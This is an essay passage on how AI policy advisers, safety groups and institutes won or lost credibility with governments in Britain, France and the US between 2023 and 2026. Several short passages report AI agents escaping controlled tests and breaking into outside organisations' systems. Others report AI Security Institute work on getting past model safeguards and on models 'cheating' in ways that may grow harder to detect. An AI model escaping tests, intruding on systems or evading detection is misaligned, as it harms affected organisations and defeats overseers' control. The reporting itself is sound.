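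Other explanations fit the same events. Macron had promoted French technology companies for most of his career and wanted a European competitor to OpenAI, so he may have needed no persuading. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, and ministers who disliked regulation. O's friendships in Paris can't account for Germany's or Italy's position. France's transparency authority had also restricted O's professional dealings with former government colleagues for three years after he left office, though this did not stop him from campaigning in public or sitting on an official committee. There is no public record of how much he said in private.

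The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Under the agreement of 8 December, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. Developers who release their models openly, as Mistral then did, are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models are in the most powerful class. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

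The concessions benefited Mistral, and the French government's resistance probably helped to secure them. O most likely contributed a well-informed case for a policy the government already favoured, much as Lindemann had done for Churchill. Mensch, as head of the only French company in the race, could have made the same case without him, though he might have had to wait longer for a meeting.

In February 2024, less than three months after the agreement, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Several members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect an independent European alternative to the large American companies. The partnership did not make the earlier arguments false, but it gave those members reason to be more sceptical the next time a start-up claimed to speak for Europe.

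## How have AI policy groups gained and lost credibility?

Many of the people whom policymakers in Washington and Paris consulted in 2023 got a hearing because they had worked in government. Groups with no former officials on staff have to earn a hearing another way, most commonly by doing work that policymakers want done but have no time for.

### Free staff work

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) builds a theory of lobbying on this kind of help. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. They don't seem to be buying votes either. One careful study found that farm groups raised their contributions by only about $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill, an amount almost anybody could pay. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists give their allies free labour, such as policy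 analysis, draft amendments, speeches and counts of expected votes. This help lets legislators do more towards goals they already share with the lobbyists.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 working hours a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A think tank saves it ten hours by writing a speech the senator was going to give anyway. If the office divides those ten hours as it divides the rest, two will go to AI and eight to everything else. The think tank does better by offering to match each hour the office spends on AI, since the same 20 hours then produce 40 hours of work. The office may even move staff time to AI from other subjects, because an hour on AI now achieves more. Hall and Deardorff think matching is closer to real lobbying, because only a legislator can propose an amendment or bargain with colleagues over it.

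The theory explains why groups that can't offer money or voters still get meetings. Congressional offices regularly call on think tanks such as the Cato Institute, few of which have a fund for campaign donations. A legislator can trust an ally who wants exactly what she wants, so she has much less need to guess at motives than the minister in Sobel's and Morris's models. She still has to worry about whether the ally is competent, and Hall and Deardorff note that a lie can ruin a lobbyist.

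A think tank has influence when its draft lets a senator propose an amendment she would not have had time to write, although a study that looked only for legislators who changed their positions would miss it. Hall and Deardorff's evidence is indirect, however. They show that their theory fits patterns other researchers had found in Congress, and leave most of its predictions for later testing.

### Four kinds of reputation

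Useful staff work builds a relationship, but an organisation that wants strangers to believe its findings needs an institutional reputation. Carpenter (2010), in *Reputation and Power*, traces how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became so powerful, and argues that its reputation was both the main source of its power and a limit on it. He distinguishes four dimensions of an agency's reputation:

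- performance, or whether it gets its job done
- morality, or whether it is honest and protects the people it is supposed to protect
- procedure, or whether it follows proper rules in reaching decisions
- technical skill, or whether it has the expertise the job requires.

In the FDA's most famous success, medical officer Frances Kelsey refused in 1960 and 1961 to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety data were inadequate. When doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, the agency looked both expert and protective, and Congress strengthened its powers in 1962. Such a reputation also makes an agency cautious, because approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation far more than delaying a good one.

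Two organisations that test AI models have public records long enough to examine in the same way. One is METR, an American nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, one of the British taskforce's first partners. The other is the government institute that the taskforce became, called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

METR's technical reputation rests largely on one measure, the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. That figure is easy for a minister to understand, and its method is open to challenge by specialists. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute used METR's horizons in its own estimate of how fast AI was advancing, so at least one government's experts trust the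 numbers enough to use them.

Another METR result probably did more for its reputation for honesty. In July 2025 METR published an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics suspect METR of wanting AI to look powerful, because many of its staff worry about the technology. Under Morris's model, this result should therefore have earned METR more trust than an alarming one.

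METR has also corrected itself in public. In March 2026 it changed its method, which cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. This openness helps its reputation for procedure but reveals a performance problem, because METR was losing the ability to measure the best models just as more people wanted to know about them. METR doesn't take AI companies' money for evaluations, but it depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes one report could refuse to share its next model.

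The UK AI Security Institute's technical reputation at first rested on other people's. Its *First Progress Report*, written when it was still a taskforce, could point only to well-known recruits and partners. By December 2025 it had two years of its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that staff had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested, but that this had become much harder, taking ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Because the report embarrassed the companies but also credited them with improvement, it is hard to dismiss as hostile or captured. The institute has since studied what it calls "cheating", when a model does something outside its task or against the rules. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it found that cheating could become harder to detect as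 models improve.

The UK AI Security Institute's moral reputation depends on who is judging. When ministers gave it that name, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Security officials could welcome the clearer purpose, while the unions and campaigners who had written to Rishi Sunak in 2023 could take it as proof that they had been right. The institute has no legal power to make a company submit a model, which protects it from one danger of a high reputation, that politicians stop questioning a powerful agency they admire.

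### ControlAI starts from nothing

METR and the institute took years to build their records, but ControlAI got policymakers' attention much faster. The nonprofit campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to escape human control. It began approaching British legislators in late 2024 (its accounts of the starting month range from September to December), when it had no contacts in Parliament.

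*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the first months of ControlAI's campaign. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, then found that writing to all of them worked better than she had expected, as long as she kept writing. At least four-fifths of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and hardly any had staff with time to research it. ControlAI asked each of them to support a public statement recognising that AI might cause human extinction and calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One in three signed, although people had warned the campaign that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

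| Up to | Meetings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians briefed | About one in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | Over 150 meetings, including 140 first briefings | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster |

The February figures come from García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, and the May figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. The two writers of the post belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. All the numbers therefore come from the campaign or people close to it, although anyone can check the public list of supporters.

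Support grew faster as it spread. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get. Growth was then steady until there were 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues. The numbers fit her account. In the forum post, lgonza gives a success rate of about 48.5% for briefings, excluding politicians who signed without one. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, that rate would produce about 78 supporters, so more than 40 of the 125 probably signed for some other reason. They may have followed a trusted colleague or responded to constituents' emails, without forming any view of ControlAI's competence.

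ControlAI did well by the standard of other British campaigns. According to lgonza, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, but it had well-connected leaders and Boris Johnson's early signature. The comparison is rough because the campaigns asked for different things. ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep its existing promise of binding regulation, so signing it may have carried little political risk for a Labour MP.

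The campaign also borrowed most of its credibility from others. García Martínez writes that she lacked the authority to convince anyone of an extinction risk by herself, so she handed parliamentarians the list of people who had signed a warning about it in May 2023 and let them read the names of famous scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies. Szilard used Einstein's name in much the same way. Once ControlAI had British supporters, it could cite them to lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the United States. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in all by March 2026, with only one employee each in Canada and Germany.

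The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords and several attempts at legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment and 11 MPs backed it, but the government did not (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*). On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its next debate was set for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,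 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance of becoming law, because bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support.

Sobel's bill is a good example of a legislative subsidy, since he had a seat in Parliament and ControlAI had the time to write. The earlier recruitment of legislators fits the theory less well. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help, but ControlAI approached everyone. This may be because most British legislators had no position on superintelligence, so the campaign had to win allies before it could subsidise them.

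ControlAI's success shows that outsiders can sometimes gain access to legislators without spending years on it, but not that they can win ministers' trust as quickly. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or groups favourable to it, and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. A backbencher can support a campaign after a 45-minute briefing because her signature commits nobody else, whereas a minister who agrees has to defend a law against the companies it would restrict.

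### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Advisers can lose credibility by making a mistake, by making an unpopular request, or through their associates and financial interests. Commentators have criticized AI safety groups on all these grounds, but angry commentary is poor evidence of what policymakers think. A policymaker who stopped consulting a group, or said publicly that she trusted it less, would be better evidence.

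The oldest accusation concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of writing in passable prose, and OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam, impersonate others or spread false news. Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, but newspapers simplified this to say the model was too dangerous to release. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after two graduate students had already built a copy, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

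There is little sign that policymakers minded. In June 2019, four months after the announcement, the House Intelligence Committee invited Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, to testify about AI-generated fakes. In 2023 Sam Altman was among the first executives the White House called in. Clark's invitation is better evidence of trust, because OpenAI was then still a small laboratory best known in the press for this decision. By 2023 the company had become much more important, which could explain Altman's invitation.

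The warning overestimated the danger of GPT-2, which did no notable harm. Much better models have since become freely available. Defenders of the delay reply that a weak model was the right one for practising cautious release, because little would be lost if the delay proved unnecessary. They can add that machine-written spam and propaganda did eventually become common.

AI companies' warnings about their models are still suspected of being hype. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for advertising their cybersecurity models as too dangerous for the public, and suggests that Altman's "fear-based marketing" backfired when legislators responded by proposing emergency controls. If that is right, legislators took seriously the warnings that the journalist distrusted.

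### The two open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if they refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused.

With this letter, the organisers deliberately used credibility to make a demanding request, and they handled parts of it badly. They had to remove several forged signatures in the first days. Musk had incorporated his own AI company earlier that month, which gave readers good reason to wonder why he wanted his competitors to stop. Some researchers who study the harms of existing systems also objected that the letter exaggerated the power of the companies' products and so helped advertise them.

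Policymakers still consulted people who had signed the pause letter. Bengio and Russell later testified to the Senate, and Bengio also advised the British taskforce. In April, a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act published their own letter. They rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for an international summit. They gave the request little weight but did not dismiss the people who made it, much as Hollander's theory predicts for people of high standing.

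The Center for AI Safety took a different approach with its statement of 30 May, which Sunak had reportedly asked three chief executives about signing. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no particular policy, so people who disagreed about pauses and licences could all sign without risking much credibility. Two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won Nobel Prizes the following year, which made the list more impressive by the time ControlAI took it into Parliament.

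The executives' signatures also gave some policymakers a reason to doubt the warning. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians sometimes told her the technology bosses were exaggerating how powerful AI was in order to attract investment. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that a financial interest made policymakers less inclined to believe a warning. She answered by pointing to scientists with less to gain, including Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares to criticise their companies. In terms of the earlier models, these were witnesses who had something to lose by giving the warning.

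Interest in these warnings later faded in Washington. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described a "vibe shift" in which competition with China had become the main concern in Congress. This change in priorities does not show a loss of trust, because a senator can believe a warning and still think China more urgent. Some legislators worried about both. At a House hearing on China, quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until "we know it's safe".

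### FTX and guilt by association

The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the best-known effective altruists, and earlier that year his foundation had promised well over $100 million to causes that included AI risk. A year after the bankruptcy, a jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. AI safety groups lost a large source of money, and some faced demands to return grants they had already received. Their opponents could also now link them to a notorious fraud, although their research was no less accurate than before.

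The events of 2023 suggest that officials did not regard that link as disqualifying. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, but the White House invited Anthropic's chief executive to its first big AI meeting less than six months after FTX went bankrupt. Britain recruited much of its taskforce from effective altruism, the movement Bankman-Fried had supported. Perhaps officials knew little about the movement, or cared more about expertise that few other people had. The scandal may still have prevented some meetings, but there would be no record of those that officials quietly declined to arrange.

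People closer to Bankman-Fried's money lost more credibility. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which had lobbied Congress with the family's support, and stepped down within weeks of FTX's collapse. A legislator asked to meet that group would have thought of FTX at once, but might never have heard that a researcher had received a grant from the foundation. Later articles in Byline Times and Politico made such connections better known by reporting who had funded whom.

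### The fight over SB 1047

AI safety groups faced a harder test in California, where they asked for a law with penalties. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety and two other organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally promoted it and helped develop it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they could have faced legal action if their failures led to a disaster.

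The sponsors asked politicians to oppose some of the state's richest companies and got further than most people expected. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how people used them.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed the bill and called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", a rare public judgement of the sponsors' credibility. She accepted that they were honest but not that they were competent. Her constituents' interests may have influenced her view, since she represents San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. Her remark is still better evidence of a policymaker's doubts than anything that followed GPT-2.

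The campaign also involved a conflict of interest. In July, Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose safety products might sell better if the bill passed. Hendrycks gave up his stake soon afterwards. The legislature still passed the bill a few weeks later, but the report gave opponents an argument they would not have had if he had sold his shares before the campaign began.

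Opponents risked their own credibility. Some told start-up founders that they could go to prison for honest mistakes, although the perjury penalty in the original text applied only to people who knowingly made false statements. Wiener removed that penalty in August. Nobody seems to have consulted these opponents less afterwards, which suggests that policymakers don't judge either side as strictly as they do in the models.

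Later events make it hard to call SB 1047 a waste of credibility. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, to advise him on an alternative. In 2025 Wiener proposed SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but dropped the most contested duties. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto. The requirements had changed much more than the backers since SB 1047. Two of the three original sponsors returned to promote the new bill, while the Center for AI Safety's political arm did not. Legislators may have trusted that group less, or it may have had other plans.

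### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner over internet access. People who had warned for years that AI systems might act outside human control could now cite a real example.

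Proposals that had looked extreme in 2023 came back. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new government department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, which could take much longer than the six months requested in 2023. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. One would require a licence to release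 an advanced model, an idea RAND's leaders had failed to get into Biden's order.

The incidents were only part of the cause. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a roundtable in April, three months earlier, where members of Congress from both parties shared their fears about the technology. Voters were worried too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of exit poll respondents at November's elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, the question combined AI with data centres, so some respondents may have been angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction.

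Policymakers can also come to believe a warning without gaining any trust in the people who gave it. A senator can learn that AI agents can escape a test by reading about Hugging Face, without hearing it from an institute. Mondaq reports that the Labour MP Darren Jones wanted governments to intervene whether or not the companies' alarming statements were genuine. Trust mattered more for establishing what had happened. In August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, which readers had better reason to believe than OpenAI's account of its own failure.

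People still disagree about whether the warnings of 2023 came too early. Critics can point out that companies released many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and that a pause would have delayed useful products to prevent dangers those models did not pose. They can add that Congress had largely turned to other concerns by 2025, so the campaigners may have used up public attention before they had good evidence. Even the incidents of 2026 partly reflected badly designed tests and fell far short of the disasters described in the letters.

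The opposing argument is that a warning has to come before the danger if anyone is to act on it. If a disaster is rare, three years without one are weak evidence against the risk, and the signatories had not said when to expect it. The attention of 2023 also had lasting results, including a British institute that could test models and a list of names that legislators still found persuasive in 2025. This seems the stronger argument about credibility, because nobody has identified a policymaker who stopped listening to the signatories after the predicted dangers failed to appear. It is weaker as a defence of the pause, since the incidents of 2026 are not evidence that a six-month pause in 2023 would have prevented them.

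The campaigners are believed again, but they have not got what they asked for. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, and the British government has rejected an emergency power to switch models off. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites a poll in which four in five Americans wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed AI down. He supports strong legislation but doubts that Congress can find the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

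## What happened to these ties when governments changed?

Most of the politicians who took advice on AI in 2023 had lost power by the end of January 2025. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives lost the British election of July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden the following January. Their advisers still knew as much about AI as before, so what happened to them next shows how much their standing had depended on who was in office. This comparison resembles the study of lobbyists whose senators left Congress, but it covers far fewer people and their fees weren't published. In the summer of 2026, renewed alarm led governments to seek advice again, and some of the people they turned to had not been involved with AI in 2023.

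### Britain under Labour

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. Sunak left Downing Street, and Michelle Donelan, the minister who had recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, lost her seat in Parliament. But on 26 July the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for making use of AI.

Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* came out in January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government said it would take all of them forward. Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made Clifford his AI adviser. Clifford left that summer for personal reasons.

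Clifford had never been a party politician, and Labour kept the public research agency he chaired. Ties like his depend on civil servants as much as on the prime minister, and British civil servants stay when governments change. Many of the officials who had worked with him on the summit were still in the department and could say whether he had done good work.

Clifford's advice did move away from the subject that had brought him to prominence. The summit had been about extreme risks, while the plan was mostly about data centres, computing power and getting public services to adopt AI. The plan did recommend that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, but Labour already intended to. Someone who had cultivated Clifford in 2023 to reach ministers about catastrophic risk would have found him still in government eighteen months later, but working mostly on other things.

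The institute survived the change of government with most of its leaders. Ian Hogarth was still its chair when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce director who had come from Sunak's private office, became the department's interim director general for AI. After Clifford left, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, succeeded him as Starmer's adviser on AI.

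Leung is the best British example for people who favour early investment. She worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI before she went to OpenAI, when few governments cared about the subject, and she later advised a Labour prime minister. But by then she had also spent two years in government, and Starmer's staff could judge her on that work. The centre helped train her, but its contacts with ministers in 2023 probably had little to do with her appointment.

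Yoshua Bengio's relationship with the British government also survived the change of government. The interim version of his international scientific report appeared under the Conservatives in May 2024, the full version under Labour in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. About 30 countries had nominated experts to help with it, so a new minister who wanted to drop the report would have had to justify the decision to other governments.

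Keeping the same people didn't protect every policy. In August 2024 Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. But Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, which was closer to what the safety groups wanted than anything Sunak had offered. No such law had passed by the autumn of 2026. The groups had access under both parties but didn't get legislation under either, so the change of government can't be the main reason they failed.

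Britain was also an easy test of whether these ties survive a change of government, because the two main parties agreed about the institute and neither had campaigned against the people who built it. The advisers who kept their places are also the ones named in announcements. A researcher who used to have coffee with one of Donelan's aides, and whose emails to the new team went unanswered, would not appear in the public record.

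### Washington after January 2025

These ties faced a much harsher test in the United States. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told officials to identify any actions taken under the order that they should undo.

The people behind the order left with the president they had worked for. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, went to Johns Hopkins University. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, resigned in February and later joined Anthropic. Jason Matheny still ran RAND, but the former colleagues who had given him easy access to the White House were gone. The earlier equation for a network of contacts describes this poorly because it models gradual losses, and nearly all of these losses happened in one month.

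Opponents of the network gained power that month too. Senator Ted Cruz, who had written the accusatory letter to Matheny, became chairman of the Commerce Committee. A RAND researcher who had once been welcome might now be under investigation by the chairman, and so could be worse off than someone with no earlier ties.

In December 2024 Trump picked David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press called "czar". Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that June and had interviewed him on *All-In*, the podcast he presents with three other investors. Their political alliance was only about six months old when he got the job, which suggests that such ties don't have to take years to build. Sacks's support was more valuable because few prominent people in Silicon Valley were backing Trump openly in early 2024.

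Other appointments rested on older ties. Michael Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and returned as his science adviser. His connection to Trump was of no use in Washington for the four years in between, but then helped him get one of the most important technology jobs in the country. Ties to politicians who lose power can go unused for years and still be useful later, as Frederick Lindemann's friendship with Winston Churchill was after Churchill's years out of office in the 1930s. But an adviser has to guess which losing politicians will come back.

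At least one newcomer seems to have entered government mainly through his writing. Dean Ball, a think-tank researcher with a widely read newsletter on AI policy, joined the White House science office in April 2025 and drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July. He had publicly opposed California's SB 1047, so his views were easy to check and suited the administration. His route into government fits Milton Friedman's account of how governments find ideas better than Allan Dafoe's.

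### Two safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Power then passed to the opposition party in both countries, and the two institutes have done very differently since.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| Later names | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
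| Leadership | Chair stayed on after the election | First director left within weeks; no permanent director in November 2026 |
| Budget | About eight times the American one | $10 million a year |
| Publication | Major report on trends in December 2025 | Stopped publishing test reports by August 2026 |

Most of the American details come from the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies don't usually want this for their examiners, so OpenAI may find the centre useful or see it as little threat.

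Two former officials also told the news agency that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since officials working near the president's staff are easier to consult and to pressure.

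The British institute may have survived because it had built a better reputation, as it had hired more people and published more. But it also had far more money and the support of both parties, and the British system doesn't replace the top layers of every department after an election. With only two institutes to compare and at least four differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

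Some of the work of 2023 also continued without the people who had promoted it. Trump cancelled the order that made companies report their safety tests, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commerce Department was reviewing leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a voluntary process. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, neither of whom was among the advisers of 2023, had encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. Government testing of frontier models was by then a familiar idea that officials could take up without consulting its original advocates, though Bessent might also have thought of it himself.

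### Anthropic and the Trump administration

Anthropic entered Trump's second term with ties to the Biden administration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attended the White House's first big AI meeting in May 2023 and backed Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. After the election, the company hired Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology on Biden's National Security Council. Companies normally gain contacts by hiring officials who have just left government. These hires brought useful knowledge, but their contacts were mostly out of office too, and Trump's allies took the hires as a sign that Anthropic sided with the Democrats.

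The company also disagreed with the administration about policy. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a White House-backed plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July, on the same terms as Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

Sacks mostly criticized Anthropic's honesty. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side, traces this criticism to a May 2025 podcast. He accepted that losing control of AI and losing jobs to it were legitimate worries, but he thought Anthropic inflated them to make headlines, and suspected "an agenda". That October he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning it wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

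A minister in Stephen Morris's model of advice would reason in much the same way, because a listener learns less from a warning that serves the speaker's interests. Sacks did not apply the same test to himself. The White House gave him ethics waivers for his and his firm's investments in AI companies, many of which would benefit from light regulation. Someone weighing the two men's claims would have had reason to discount both and look for evidence from people with less at stake.

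The worst break was over the military's use of Anthropic's models. The company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

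A friendlier company might have had the same quarrel, since the two sides wanted incompatible things. One reason to think relationships also mattered is that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and Sam Altman said it included similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If he was right, the Pentagon accepted limits from one company close to those it had refused from another. Critics replied that OpenAI's terms were looser, in which case the substance of the dispute is enough to explain the quarrel.

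Relations then improved unevenly. In April Amodei met Wiles and Bessent at the White House to discuss Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. But on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the company could not check its users' citizenship and had to cut everyone off, and it said it had been given about 90 minutes' warning.

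By the autumn the government was dealing with Anthropic again. The company signed Trump's accord on AI safety in September and was among those that his AI task force met in December. If its standing had truly recovered, it would presumably have got more notice in June. The better explanation is that the government could not sensibly ignore the maker of Mythos, whatever it thought of Amodei. Anthropic's access therefore doesn't show that anyone believes the company. In August Sacks was still attacking Amodei's proposal for federal testing of models, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

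Curi also describes rival camps within the government, with Bessent and Wiles open to some oversight and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael wary of it. Anthropic seems to have made more progress with Bessent and Wiles. Michael had handled the Pentagon's negotiations with the company in February. For an outsider, which camp was winning that month could matter more than the administration's overall view of the company.

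### Whom governments heard in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and governments again had to decide quickly whom to ask. By then they had over two and a half years' more experience of AI than before Bletchley.

Policymakers turned to the companies first. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and six days later the heads of several companies came to the White House to sign a voluntary accord. IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) summarises the accord as internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight. Anthropic already had a history with the Security Council; its co-founder Jack Clark had spoken at the council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. But the council had an obvious reason to invite the companies this time, because their agents had escaped.

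Geoffrey Hinton took his warnings to members of Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in calling for limits on AI. The two men had appeared together at Georgetown University in November 2025, so their relationship predated the incidents, but only recently. By then, Hinton's credibility already came mostly from his scientific standing and his departure from Google, and Sanders was ready to be persuaded.

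On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

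According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton is a lawyer who spent more than two decades at the firm Sullivan & Cromwell, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and later served as a federal prosecutor in New York. He had been intelligence director for two months when Trump gave him responsibility for AI as well. His long record with Trump explains the choice better than any knowledge of the technology, although he had set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice and had regulated an industry he did not come from. By contrast, when Britain chose Hogarth in 2023, Sunak's government wanted someone who knew the field and had no documented tie to ministers.

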